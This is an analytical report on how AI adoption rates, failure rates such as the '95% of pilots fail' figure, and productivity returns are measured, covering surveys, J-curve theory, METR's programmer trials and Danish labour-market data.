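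The scale also mixes using AI with selling it. Amphenol makes electrical connectors, including some for AI data centres, and its score rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025. The increase may reflect its sales to companies building AI more than any change in how its own staff work. This could also partly explain why high scores are concentrated in the technology sector.

Yu and colleagues compared their average score for each industry with two other sources. The correlation with the Census Bureau's figures for 2023 and 2024 was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with Ramp's payment data was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. These correlations are high for such different measures, but they only support the ranking of industries. They can't confirm that 11% is the right level, because they would be the same if every company's score were a point too high.

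Yu and colleagues also compared the scores with profits. Outside the technology sector, companies' net profit margins were about 2.7 percentage points lower at the pilot stage (a score of 3) than when AI was absent from their reports, and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. They call this a J-curve, a dip followed by a larger rise. In the technology sector there was no clear dip, and margins at the top score were about 5 points higher.

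The evidence for the upper part of the curve is weak, because only 19 companies outside the technology sector had scored 5. The dip is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for conditions in each sector and year. More profitable companies may be better able to afford AI, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the higher margins.

The researchers measured productivity as revenue per employee and found no gain. Outside the technology sector, companies with scores of 2 or 3 had about 4% less revenue per employee, and those with scores of 4 or 5 showed no significant difference. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, since a company can raise it by handing work to contractors. Even so, the findings don't support using the higher profit margins as proof that AI made staff more productive.

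### How far up the ladder each claim reaches

The table below places these claims on the six steps between a purchase and a higher profit. None gets as far as a realised saving. "Tried" means the answer shows only that a trial took place, although many of the companies or workers have gone further.

| Claim | Question behind it | Rung it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 45% of Ramp's customers had adopted AI in late 2025 | Did the company pay for an AI product? | Bought |
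| ChatGPT Enterprise output grew sevenfold (Chatterji and colleagues) | How much text did the software produce for paying customers? | Bought, with growing use |
| 53% of US employees use AI at work (Kemp) | Do you use it at least a few times a year? | Tried |
| 16% of US employees use AI daily (Kemp) | Do you use it every day? | Regular use by individuals, with or without the employer |
| 25% of US businesses use AI (Census Bureau, November 2026) | Did the business use it in any function in the last two weeks? | Tried |
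| 78% of US workers have an employer that uses AI (Atlanta Fed, 2025) | Does your company use it? (asked of executives, weighted by staff) | Tried |
| 89% of organisations use AI (McKinsey, 2026) | Does your organisation regularly use it in at least one function? | In production somewhere, if "regularly" is accurate |
| 10% of US businesses use AI (Census Bureau, October 2025) | Did the business use it to produce goods or services in the last two weeks? | In production, or a trial on real work |
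| 21% of S&P 500 companies use AI in production or more deeply (Yu and colleagues) | Does the annual report describe production use with expected financial results, or AI at the centre of the business? | In production |
| 11% of S&P 500 companies have deeply integrated AI (Yu and colleagues) | Does the annual report describe AI throughout the company's operations? | In production, and possibly used by most intended staff |

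## Where failure rates such as 95% come from

A failure rate, like an adoption rate, depends on whom it counts and what they had to do to qualify. Several of the best-known failure rates for automation software began as, for example, a consultant's impression or a forecast, and other people then repeated them as if they were measurements.

### EY's 30 to 50%

EY wrote in its 2016 paper listing the common faults of RPA projects that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial RPA projects fail. It didn't say how many projects it had seen or what it counted as a failure, and it explained in the same passage that companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong.

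Being asked to help with failed projects can greatly distort a consultant's impression of how often projects fail. Suppose 1,000 companies try a first robot and 150 of them fail, a rate of 15%. Half of the 150 ask EY for help, while EY sees only one in ten of the 850 successful projects. EY would then have seen 75 failures and 85 successes, a failure rate of 47%.

In November 2019, a notice on EY's tax news site, *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations*, attributed the figure to "an EY study" rather than an impression and dropped the words "as many as". EY may have done a study in the meantime, but the notice repeats the 2016 range exactly and, as before, applies it to "initial RPA projects".

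By contrast, the high satisfaction with RPA in Deloitte's 2018 survey probably overstates RPA's success, because a company that gave up after its pilot wouldn't have been among the satisfied users.

### What Project NANDA counted

The most famous failure rate for generative AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July report in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from the technology. They produced the report with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and is building infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

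The only numbers in the report that lead to 95% are in a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. The last column below shows what share of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

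The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% that implemented a custom AI tool. Most of those counted as failures had never piloted one, since 80% of all the organisations hadn't. For general-purpose models, Challapally and colleagues calculated that about 83% of pilots led to implementation. The same calculation for custom tools gives 25%, but they didn't include it and instead wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

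Even the 25% is a share of organisations, not pilots. If four organisations each run five pilots and one pilot succeeds, a quarter of the organisations have succeeded but only 5% of the pilots have. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many it had deployed at scale, so they could probably have calculated a rate per pilot, but the report doesn't include one.

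It does report that partnerships with outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. If both rates cover the same pilots as the chart, the overall rate must be between 33% and 67%, and both 5% and 25% are below that range.

Challapally and colleagues also define success in more than one way. Under the chart, a tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it succeeded if it was deployed beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and returns were measured six months after the pilot. A tool that earned slightly more than it cost could fail the first test and pass the second. The summary also treats general-purpose chatbots as producing no return because they mainly improve individual productivity, although productivity was enough for a custom tool to count as a success.

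The study's timing also put large companies at a disadvantage. They typically needed nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, and the research ended in June 2025, so a large company that began a pilot after September 2024 would usually have counted as a failure even if it was on schedule. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their observation period may have been too short for complex systems and that their results may understate success.

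The sample was also very small. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers that the chart is based on the 52 interviews. In that case, 5% is two or three organisations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The corrected figure of 25% is even less certain, since it would come from about ten organisations. People who quote it as proof that AI pilots do well are relying on the same weak data.

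### From organisations to pilots

Most people first saw the figure in Fortune on August 18, 2025. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, wrote that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, which turned a share of organisations into a share of pilots. The report's summary had contributed to this change by describing 5% of pilots as "extracting millions in value", a much higher bar than not failing. Estrada also described the evidence as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report was based on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

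Three days later Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, repeated the larger sample and linked the report to that week's fall in technology shares. He also cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI startups as another cause, and thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. Both Fortune articles said that tools companies built themselves succeeded only one-third as often as purchased ones, but the report's figures are 33% and 67%, or about half as often.

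Hardly any of these readers could check the original. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, requested the report through a form on the project's website and received nothing, then found a copy on LinkedIn. His post there, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, is the most careful of the early criticisms. Werbach couldn't find any support for the claim of zero returns. The interviewers asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return from any deployment, but the report doesn't include the answers. He concluded that Project NANDA should release its full data or retract the report. He also wrote that the lack of proof that most deployments fail doesn't prove that they succeed.

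The technology analyst Raynovich (2025) was harsher in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, and his argument was weaker. He said a 95% failure rate was impossible because his firm had collected more than 130 case studies of companies that reported gains from AI. But if 2,600 companies had tried AI and 95% had failed, there would still be 130 successes to collect. Raynovich admits that his database favours success stories.

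Several critics point to the authors' interests. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents in some capacity. They concluded that current tools fail because they don't remember or learn, recommended agents as the remedy, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would decide which vendors succeed. They also warned that time to choose was running out. NANDA's name is on the cover, but most newspapers called the work an MIT study. Kahn saw no sign that the project had skewed the results.

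The report's defenders value its interviews more than the percentage. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) noted that even critics recognised a common experience in the report, which was that returns hadn't arrived as expected. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, reads the report as a warning about how hard companies find it to fit AI into their work.

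The interviews contain believable detail. One lawyer kept using ChatGPT because the summaries from her firm's $50,000 contract-analysis tool were rigid. A chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations in a year and thought one or two were useful. Staff rated reluctance to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle, much as Gill had found with expert systems. These accounts are good evidence that such problems exist, but not of how common they are.

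Wiblin calls the 95% figure one of the "most enduring and widely cited statistics" in the reaction against AI hype, and writers were still repeating it as fact in late 2026. By then, the software it described was built on models about two years old.

### The 85%, the 87% and the 80%

Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Gartner gave no data source for the forecast. At the time, 4% of the chief information officers in its survey had implemented AI, so the forecast was mostly about projects that didn't exist yet. An erroneous outcome also isn't the same as failure, because a system can make biased decisions for years while its owner considers it a success.

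A vendor white paper soon announced that 85% of AI projects "FAIL". The International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* traced this claim to Gartner's sentence and found that the white paper, which promoted the vendor's method of adapting language software to other countries, had no data of its own. The article also pointed out that nobody had studied a systematic sample of AI projects to see how many failed. In a later survey, Gartner (2022) reported that on average 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production. Reaching production doesn't prove that a project was useful, but this result is hard to reconcile with 85% of projects failing.

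The claim that 87% of data-science projects never reach production usually traces back to a 2019 VentureBeat article about a conference session with executives from IBM and the clothing company Gap. The article doesn't name a study. A data scientist interviewed in Packt's *Why AI projects fail* objects to the measure because a model that stays out of production isn't necessarily a failed project. He works for a drug company, in an industry where over 80% of vaccines also fail.

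The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail became popular through a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Their introduction cited the 80% figure as an estimate by others and said it was twice the failure rate of IT projects without AI. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly described the figure as research cited by RAND. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented it as RAND's own finding and misreported the comparison group as "technology-related startups".

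The German business site MyBusinessFuture went furthest, giving the rate as 80.3% and describing it as the result of a RAND "meta-analysis" of 65 company AI projects over three years. The 65 were people, not projects, and the original estimate had no decimal place. A rate of 80.3% is also impossible with 65 projects, because 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%. The site adds that Gartner confirmed the figure in April 2026, but Gartner reported that 20% of the AI uses it had asked about failed outright.

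### The older dispute over IT projects

People argued about failure rates for ordinary software long before AI. The Standish Group, an American research firm, reported in its first CHAOS report in 1994 that 16% of IT projects succeeded, 53% were "challenged" and 31% failed. A successful project finished on time, on budget and with all the features first specified. A challenged project was finished but missed at least one of those targets, and a failed one was cancelled.

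Eveleens and Verhoef (2010, *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*) argued that Standish's definitions measure how well people estimate, not how well projects turn out. Suppose one company budgets £1 million for an invoice system and spends £1.1 million, while another budgets £2 million for the same system and spends £1.9 million. The first project counts as "challenged" and the second as a success, although the second cost £800,000 more. A manager can raise the success rate by padding every budget.

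Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that the resulting rates were misleading. Organisations differ in their tendency to over- or underestimate, so nobody can interpret an average of their results. Standish's chairman replied that readers should treat its reports as opinion.

The dispute matters for AI because a claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects depends on the failure rate of those other projects. The 1994 rate is 31% if only cancelled projects count as failures, and 84% if everything short of full success does. The higher rate is about the same as the figures people quote to show that AI is unusually risky.

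### What a sound failure rate needs

A useful failure rate needs a defined population, such as every AI pilot that a group of companies began in a given year. Choosing the group at the start keeps researchers from missing projects that people have stopped talking about, and it excludes companies that never ran a pilot.

Someone has to set the test of success before the results are known. Otherwise managers can redefine it, as the university's IT manager may have done when he judged his RPA pilot by what the team had learned. The failure rate also depends on how strict the test is. Romero contrasts the 95% with an October 2025 Wharton report in which 75% of companies were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. A company with a small gain could pass Wharton's test but fail NANDA's.

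The test also needs a deadline. In this invented example, 100 companies each start one AI pilot in January. After a year, 30 companies have cancelled, 40 are still testing and 30 have the tool in production, of which 12 have covered their costs. After two years, 45 have cancelled and 55 have the tool in production, of which 35 have covered their costs.

| What counts as failure | After one year | After two years |
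|---|---|---|
| The company has cancelled the project | 30% | 45% |
| The tool isn't in production | 70% | 45% |
| The project hasn't covered its costs | 88% | 65% |

All six numbers describe the same 100 projects. A writer who wanted a gloomy headline would choose 88%, and a vendor would choose 30%.

Finally, readers need the failure rate for comparable projects without AI, judged by the same test over the same period. If 60% of new accounting systems fail to cover their costs within two years, a 65% failure rate for AI projects is close to normal for office software. Accepting a high failure rate can even be sensible if the attempts are cheap. Ten pilots that cost £20,000 each are a good investment if nine fail and the tenth saves £500,000.

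### The best recent figures

No recent survey meets all of these conditions, but some come closer than the study behind the 95% figure. Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, in November and December 2025, how their uses of AI had turned out. They said 28% of these uses had fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% had failed outright, and the remaining 52% were in between. Someone could therefore quote a failure rate of 20% from this survey, or 72% by counting partial successes and unfinished work as failures.

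The survey covers a clear but narrow population, and the test is whether each project met the managers' expectations. Managers who expected too much would report more failures for equally good software. Gartner thinks this happened, because many of the managers who reported a failure said they had wanted too much too soon. Failures were most common where AI was supposed to repair systems by itself or manage whole workflows, and successes were most common in handling IT support requests. The survey has no time limit and no comparison with other IT projects.

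S&P Global's 2025 survey found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. *The AI Failure Pattern Library* (Sneider, 2026) reports that the survey had 1,006 respondents in March 2025. Kahn reported the result as 42% of generative AI pilots, but the figure was again a share of companies. At the project level, S&P Global estimated that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its trials.

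The jump from 17% to 42% is more informative than either figure alone because both come from the same survey, a year apart. It could mean that results got worse, or that companies had started many more trials in 2024 and were now choosing between them. Counting only companies that dropped "most" of their projects also sets an odd threshold. A company that drops six of ten projects is counted, while one that drops four isn't, even if the first company's four remaining projects are worth more than the second's six.

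In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a quarter of the business and technology leaders surveyed said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and just over half expected to reach that level within three to six months. The other three-quarters had not necessarily failed, since some of their experiments were still running. Repeating the survey would show whether the leaders had been too optimistic.

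Forecasts need the same care as survey results. Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027, and described most projects at the time as early experiments driven by hype. This is a better forecast than the 85% of 2018 because it specifies the kind of project, an observable event and a deadline, but it has no stated sample behind it. Even after 2027, it would be wrong to cite the figure as a measured failure rate unless someone had counted the cancellations.

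## Whether missing returns are late or absent

Counting failed projects after a year or two doesn't show which will never pay off and which will pay off later. The most quoted figure on AI and profits has the same weakness. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any operating profit. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had found 39% a year earlier, and the two-point difference could easily be chance. Companies were using AI more, however. Among organisations that use it, Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

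There are four common explanations for a weak return. Applied to a tool that checks invoices, they are:

- The tool does little. Clerks spend as long checking its answers as they used to spend on the invoices.
- The gains are real, but nobody measures them. Suppliers get answers a day sooner, and no line in the accounts records it.
- The gains will come after the company reorganises. At present every approved bill still waits a week for a manager's signature.
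- The gains go to someone else. The vendor raises its fee, or competitors buy the same tool and everyone cuts prices.

Missing returns are probably late at some companies and absent at others. A finance director needs to know which applies to hers, because she should drop a useless tool but keep one whose benefits will come later.

### Computers and electric motors

Economists had the same argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for more than two decades, yet growth in output per worker had slowed. This became known as the productivity paradox. From the mid-1990s American productivity grew at nearly twice its earlier rate for about ten years, so at least part of the return was probably late.

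In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered the electric motor as a precedent for late returns. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not reach about half until around 1920. Many early buyers replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in single-storey buildings, instead of crowding them around a shaft. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s.

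David's example shows that returns can arrive after a long delay, but he chose it knowing that they had. Machines that factory owners waited 20 years for and then scrapped are mostly forgotten, so a list of famous technologies with late returns can't show how often waiting leads to returns.

In a 2002 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang looked for evidence of the delayed investment by comparing the stock-market value of large American companies with the assets those companies owned. Each $1 of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, with a plausible range of about $4 to $20. Investors were presumably not paying that much for the machines, so the researchers attributed the rest to things companies build around computers, such as trained staff and redesigned procedures. Well-managed companies may also buy more computers and be worth more for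 unrelated reasons. But a large hidden cost fits the experience of ERP buyers, who usually spent more on consultants, training and reorganisation than on software.

### How a productivity J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out what such hidden spending does to productivity statistics. They started from the standard growth-accounting equation:

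Output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth) + productivity growth

Statisticians can measure every term in the equation except the last, productivity growth, so they calculate it as whatever is left over. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1.5%, and capital receives a third of income. Capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth and labour for another, which leaves one percentage point for productivity.

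The remainder is wrong if companies produce something the statistics leave out. When staff redesign a process, their wages count as input, but the redesigned process doesn't count as output. In an invented example, a company with 100 workers moves ten of them to process redesign for a year. Each worker making goods produces £100,000 worth a year at first, and a successful redesign raises that by 8%.

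| | Before | Redesign year | Next year, if the redesign works | Next year, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output | £10.0m | £9.0m | £10.8m | £10.0m |
| Measured output per worker | £100,000 | £90,000 | £108,000 | £100,000 |
| Change from the year before | – | −10% | +20% | +11% |

If the redesign works, the company's actual productivity never fell. In the redesign year it produced £9 million of goods and a better process worth at least the £1 million of output it gave up. In that case, the 20% rise overstates the improvement, which is 8%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

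If the redesign fails, the measured fall in output was accurate, because the ten workers produced nothing of value. Measured output per worker still rises by 11% the next year because they go back to making goods. A recovery after a dip is therefore weak evidence of a J-curve. For a J-curve, output has to rise above its original level by enough to repay the cost. In this example, the successful redesign brings in an extra £0.8 million a year, so it repays the lost £1 million in 15 months.

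For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derived the size of the error in measured productivity growth:

True growth − measured growth = hidden investment per $1 of measured investment × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of capital)

The full version adds this up over every kind of capital. Suppose companies invest $4 in training and redesign for every $1 they spend on AI systems, and AI systems account for 1% of output. If AI investment grows by 30% a year and capital by 5%, the statistics understate productivity growth by one percentage point (4 × 1% × 25%). If AI investment then levels off while capital still grows by 5%, they overstate it by 0.2 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

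Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden multiplier from share prices, as the 2002 study had done. They found a substantial J-curve for software and a weaker one for computer hardware. After correcting for hidden investment, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and by this estimate the official statistics still understated productivity 30 years after Solow's remark. Anyone who appeals to a J-curve should allow that the late gains may take decades to appear in the statistics.

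They also asked in 2018 whether AI could already explain the slowdown in American growth, which was reducing output by about $107 billion a year. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so AI could account for the whole gap if each of those dollars came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They called this "not implausible", given an estimate of $11.80 for each dollar invested in computers. The calculation shows how much hidden investment the explanation would require, but not that companies made it. They thought AI was too small to explain much of the slowdown in earlier years.

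### AI in American factories

The best direct evidence of a dip and recovery with AI comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau, which surveyed plants in 2021 about AI in jobs such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The law required companies to answer, and 68% did. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI. The survey came before ChatGPT, so these were systems such as machine vision.

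McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for many other differences between plants. A second method gave a loss of about 44%. It relied on differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back, so it applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI. It also assumes that those skills affect productivity only through AI use, which may not be true, so the 44% estimate is much less reliable than the finding that the effect was negative.

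This dip was mostly real, unlike the invented company's. AI-using plants held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest losses, about half of which came from abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production problems. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms.

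The early adopters later grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity at younger plants. Greater use was also associated with 0.8% employment growth at firms of all ages, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. But these results cover only businesses that survived. If AI helped to bankrupt some of the weakest, their disappearance would make the remaining adopters look better. The data also don't show when each plant adopted AI, so McElheran and colleagues couldn't find when losses turned into gains.

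### When a J-curve becomes an excuse

The main objection to the J-curve is that people can use it to excuse any failure. In the example, the redesign year looks the same whether the project will succeed or not, so a vendor can tell a disappointed customer that the dip proves the plan is working. Executives can tell their board the same thing every year. Used this way, the J-curve is like the upward slope on Gartner's hype cycle, a promise that gains will follow disappointment.

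Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. Their theory predicts that investors will value companies with useful hidden assets, such as trained staff, at more than their visible assets cost. That prediction was a reasonable check on computers, but it's a poor one for AI during a boom, when a high share price may reflect investors' enthusiasm instead of hidden assets.

Other evidence can distinguish delay from absence:

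- Companies that adopted the same tool earlier should gain more than those that adopted it recently.
- Gains should be larger at companies that redesigned work around the tool. Researchers also need to check that these companies weren't already improving faster.
- Gains should grow over time within the same companies and exceed the cost of the change.

A company can apply a simpler test to itself. If returns are late because staff are redesigning work, somebody there should be able to name those staff, describe what they have changed and give a date by which costs should fall. A company that has only bought licences isn't in the early part of a J-curve, because it has made no hidden investment that could produce returns later.

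### Do the tools speed up the work?

Studies of single tasks are the best evidence on whether a tool does anything useful, because researchers can compare the same kind of work with and without it. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) summarises two well-known examples. In one, an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices. In the other, an experiment with management consultants, AI improved performance on tasks it could do well, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier.

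METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, ran the most discussed trial between February and June 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list a total of 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The programmers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. METR (2025) considered this overestimate a more reliable finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold elsewhere.

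The finding about misjudgement matters for every survey of time saved, but 16 people working on large projects they already knew well can't represent office workers or even most programmers. The tools also improved quickly. In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. The ten programmers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time on jobs with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero effect.

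METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants kept some jobs out of the trial for the same reason. One said he avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each job had taken. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

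An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the programmer. Together, the trials suggest that AI was making many experienced programmers faster by the end of 2025, but they don't establish by how much. The speedup will become harder to measure as fewer people agree to work without the tools.

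METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and half said AI made them at least three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they typically answered between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference comes partly from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI she might never have built it.

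Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions, and concluded that the two whose published work it could examine had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Even so, it seems very unlikely that none of these workers benefited, so it is hard to argue that the tools do little for software and research work in 2026.

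### What companies report

The gains are much harder to find in whole companies. Yotzov and colleagues also asked their nearly 6,000 executives what AI had changed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had made no difference to their company's productivity, defined as sales volume per employee. More than 90% saw no effect on employment. The four national surveys ran between November 2025 and January 2026. The sample is better than most because the central banks behind three of the surveys recruited real chief executives and finance directors without paying them.

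The average effect on productivity was a gain of 0.29% over three years. Executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average therefore comes almost entirely from the one company in nine that reported a change, typically a gain of two or three percent. The average may be too low, because few executives could detect an improvement of half a percent among everything else that affects sales. If the other 89% had each gained half a percent without noticing, the true average would be about 0.7%.

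The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain so far. Executives in these panels have predicted their companies' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, but their predictions about AI may be less reliable. They could check the earlier forecasts against company accounts, which don't show what sales would have been without AI.

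In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. By 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, and 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. These answers fit the delayed-returns explanation, in which managers are right that AI will reduce headcount but expect it much too early. They would also fit if the expected cuts were never going to happen.

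McKinsey's profit figure is a weak test of whether AI's returns are merely late. If the benefits grow with experience, the share of respondents reporting some profit from AI should rise, and it didn't. But Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed a sample of people and did not follow the same companies from year to year, so newer users may have diluted the results of experienced ones. The figure also misses growth within a company, because one whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would be counted the same way in both years. The share of "high performers", which get at least 5% of profit from AI, should be better at detecting growth, and it also stayed flat at about 6%.

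High performers were more likely to have redesigned workflows around AI, as the J-curve predicts, but capable managers could explain both the redesign and the profit. People who credit AI with large profits may also be more likely to call their changes fundamental. Yu and colleagues found a dip and a rise in margins among S&P 500 companies, but that finding has much the same problem.

### What happened to Danish workers

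People asked for their opinions can overlook gains or imagine them, so the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used official records. In late 2023 and late 2024 they surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people answered each time. The economists linked the answers to monthly tax-based records and compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

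*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect of chatbots on pay or recorded hours after two years and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots, even with training and a company version of the software, showed no change in employment or total wages compared with other workplaces.

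Chatbots did change work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of these things, 41% had used one. In workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17% of users had taken on new kinds of tasks. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot also had more to do, because they had to detect homework written by AI.

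An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported average time savings of only 3%, which helps to explain why pay hadn't moved. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the paper, the result also held for early adopters and for workplaces that had invested substantially. If returns were merely late, these groups should have been the first to show them. This counts only weakly against the delay explanation, because the early adopters had used chatbots for two years at most, and factories took a generation to reorganise around electric motors.

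The Danish study doesn't test whether employers gained, because its financial records on companies ended in 2022. A company that gets 5% more work from the same staff at the same pay would show no effect in these data. The comparison could also miss changes that affected users and non-users equally, such as a pay rise across a whole occupation.

Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average. People who change jobs usually do so for more pay, so the difference doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on earnings.

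### Who keeps the gains

AI's benefits will not appear in some measures if they go to customers, vendors or staff. The table shows what three common measures should record when AI lets the same staff produce more, assuming researchers adjust sales for price changes.

| Who gets the gain | Company profit | Sales volume per employee | Workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | Rises | Rises | No change |
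| Customers, through lower prices | No change | Rises | No change |
| The AI vendor, through its fees | No change | Rises | No change |
| Staff, through higher pay | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Staff, through an easier day | No change | No change | No change |

Fees and lower prices could therefore explain McKinsey's flat profit figure, and about 20% of its respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it. But they can't easily explain the answers Yotzov and colleagues got, since a fee paid to a vendor doesn't reduce the volume of sales per employee. Those answers could be explained by employees using the time AI saved them to work less, but in Denmark 85% of users said they spent that time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. By early 2026 the gains in most companies were probably still small, although executives may have missed modest ones.

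AI developers' sales are the strongest evidence on the other side. Customers usually stop paying for a tool they find useless, and existing customers of ChatGPT Enterprise have greatly increased their use of it. A payment shows that the buyer expected the tool to be worth at least its price. But if a company pays £70,000 a year for a tool that saves £75,000, the vendor records £70,000 in sales while the customer's profit rises by only £5,000. During a boom, some companies also pay for tools in the hope of savings that never arrive. Renewals by customers who have measured their costs are better evidence of value than first-year sales.

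Counts of code written by AI have a similar limitation. According to METR, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in early 2026. That is a lot of work for a new product. But a commit may fix a serious fault or change one comment, and somebody still has to review it.

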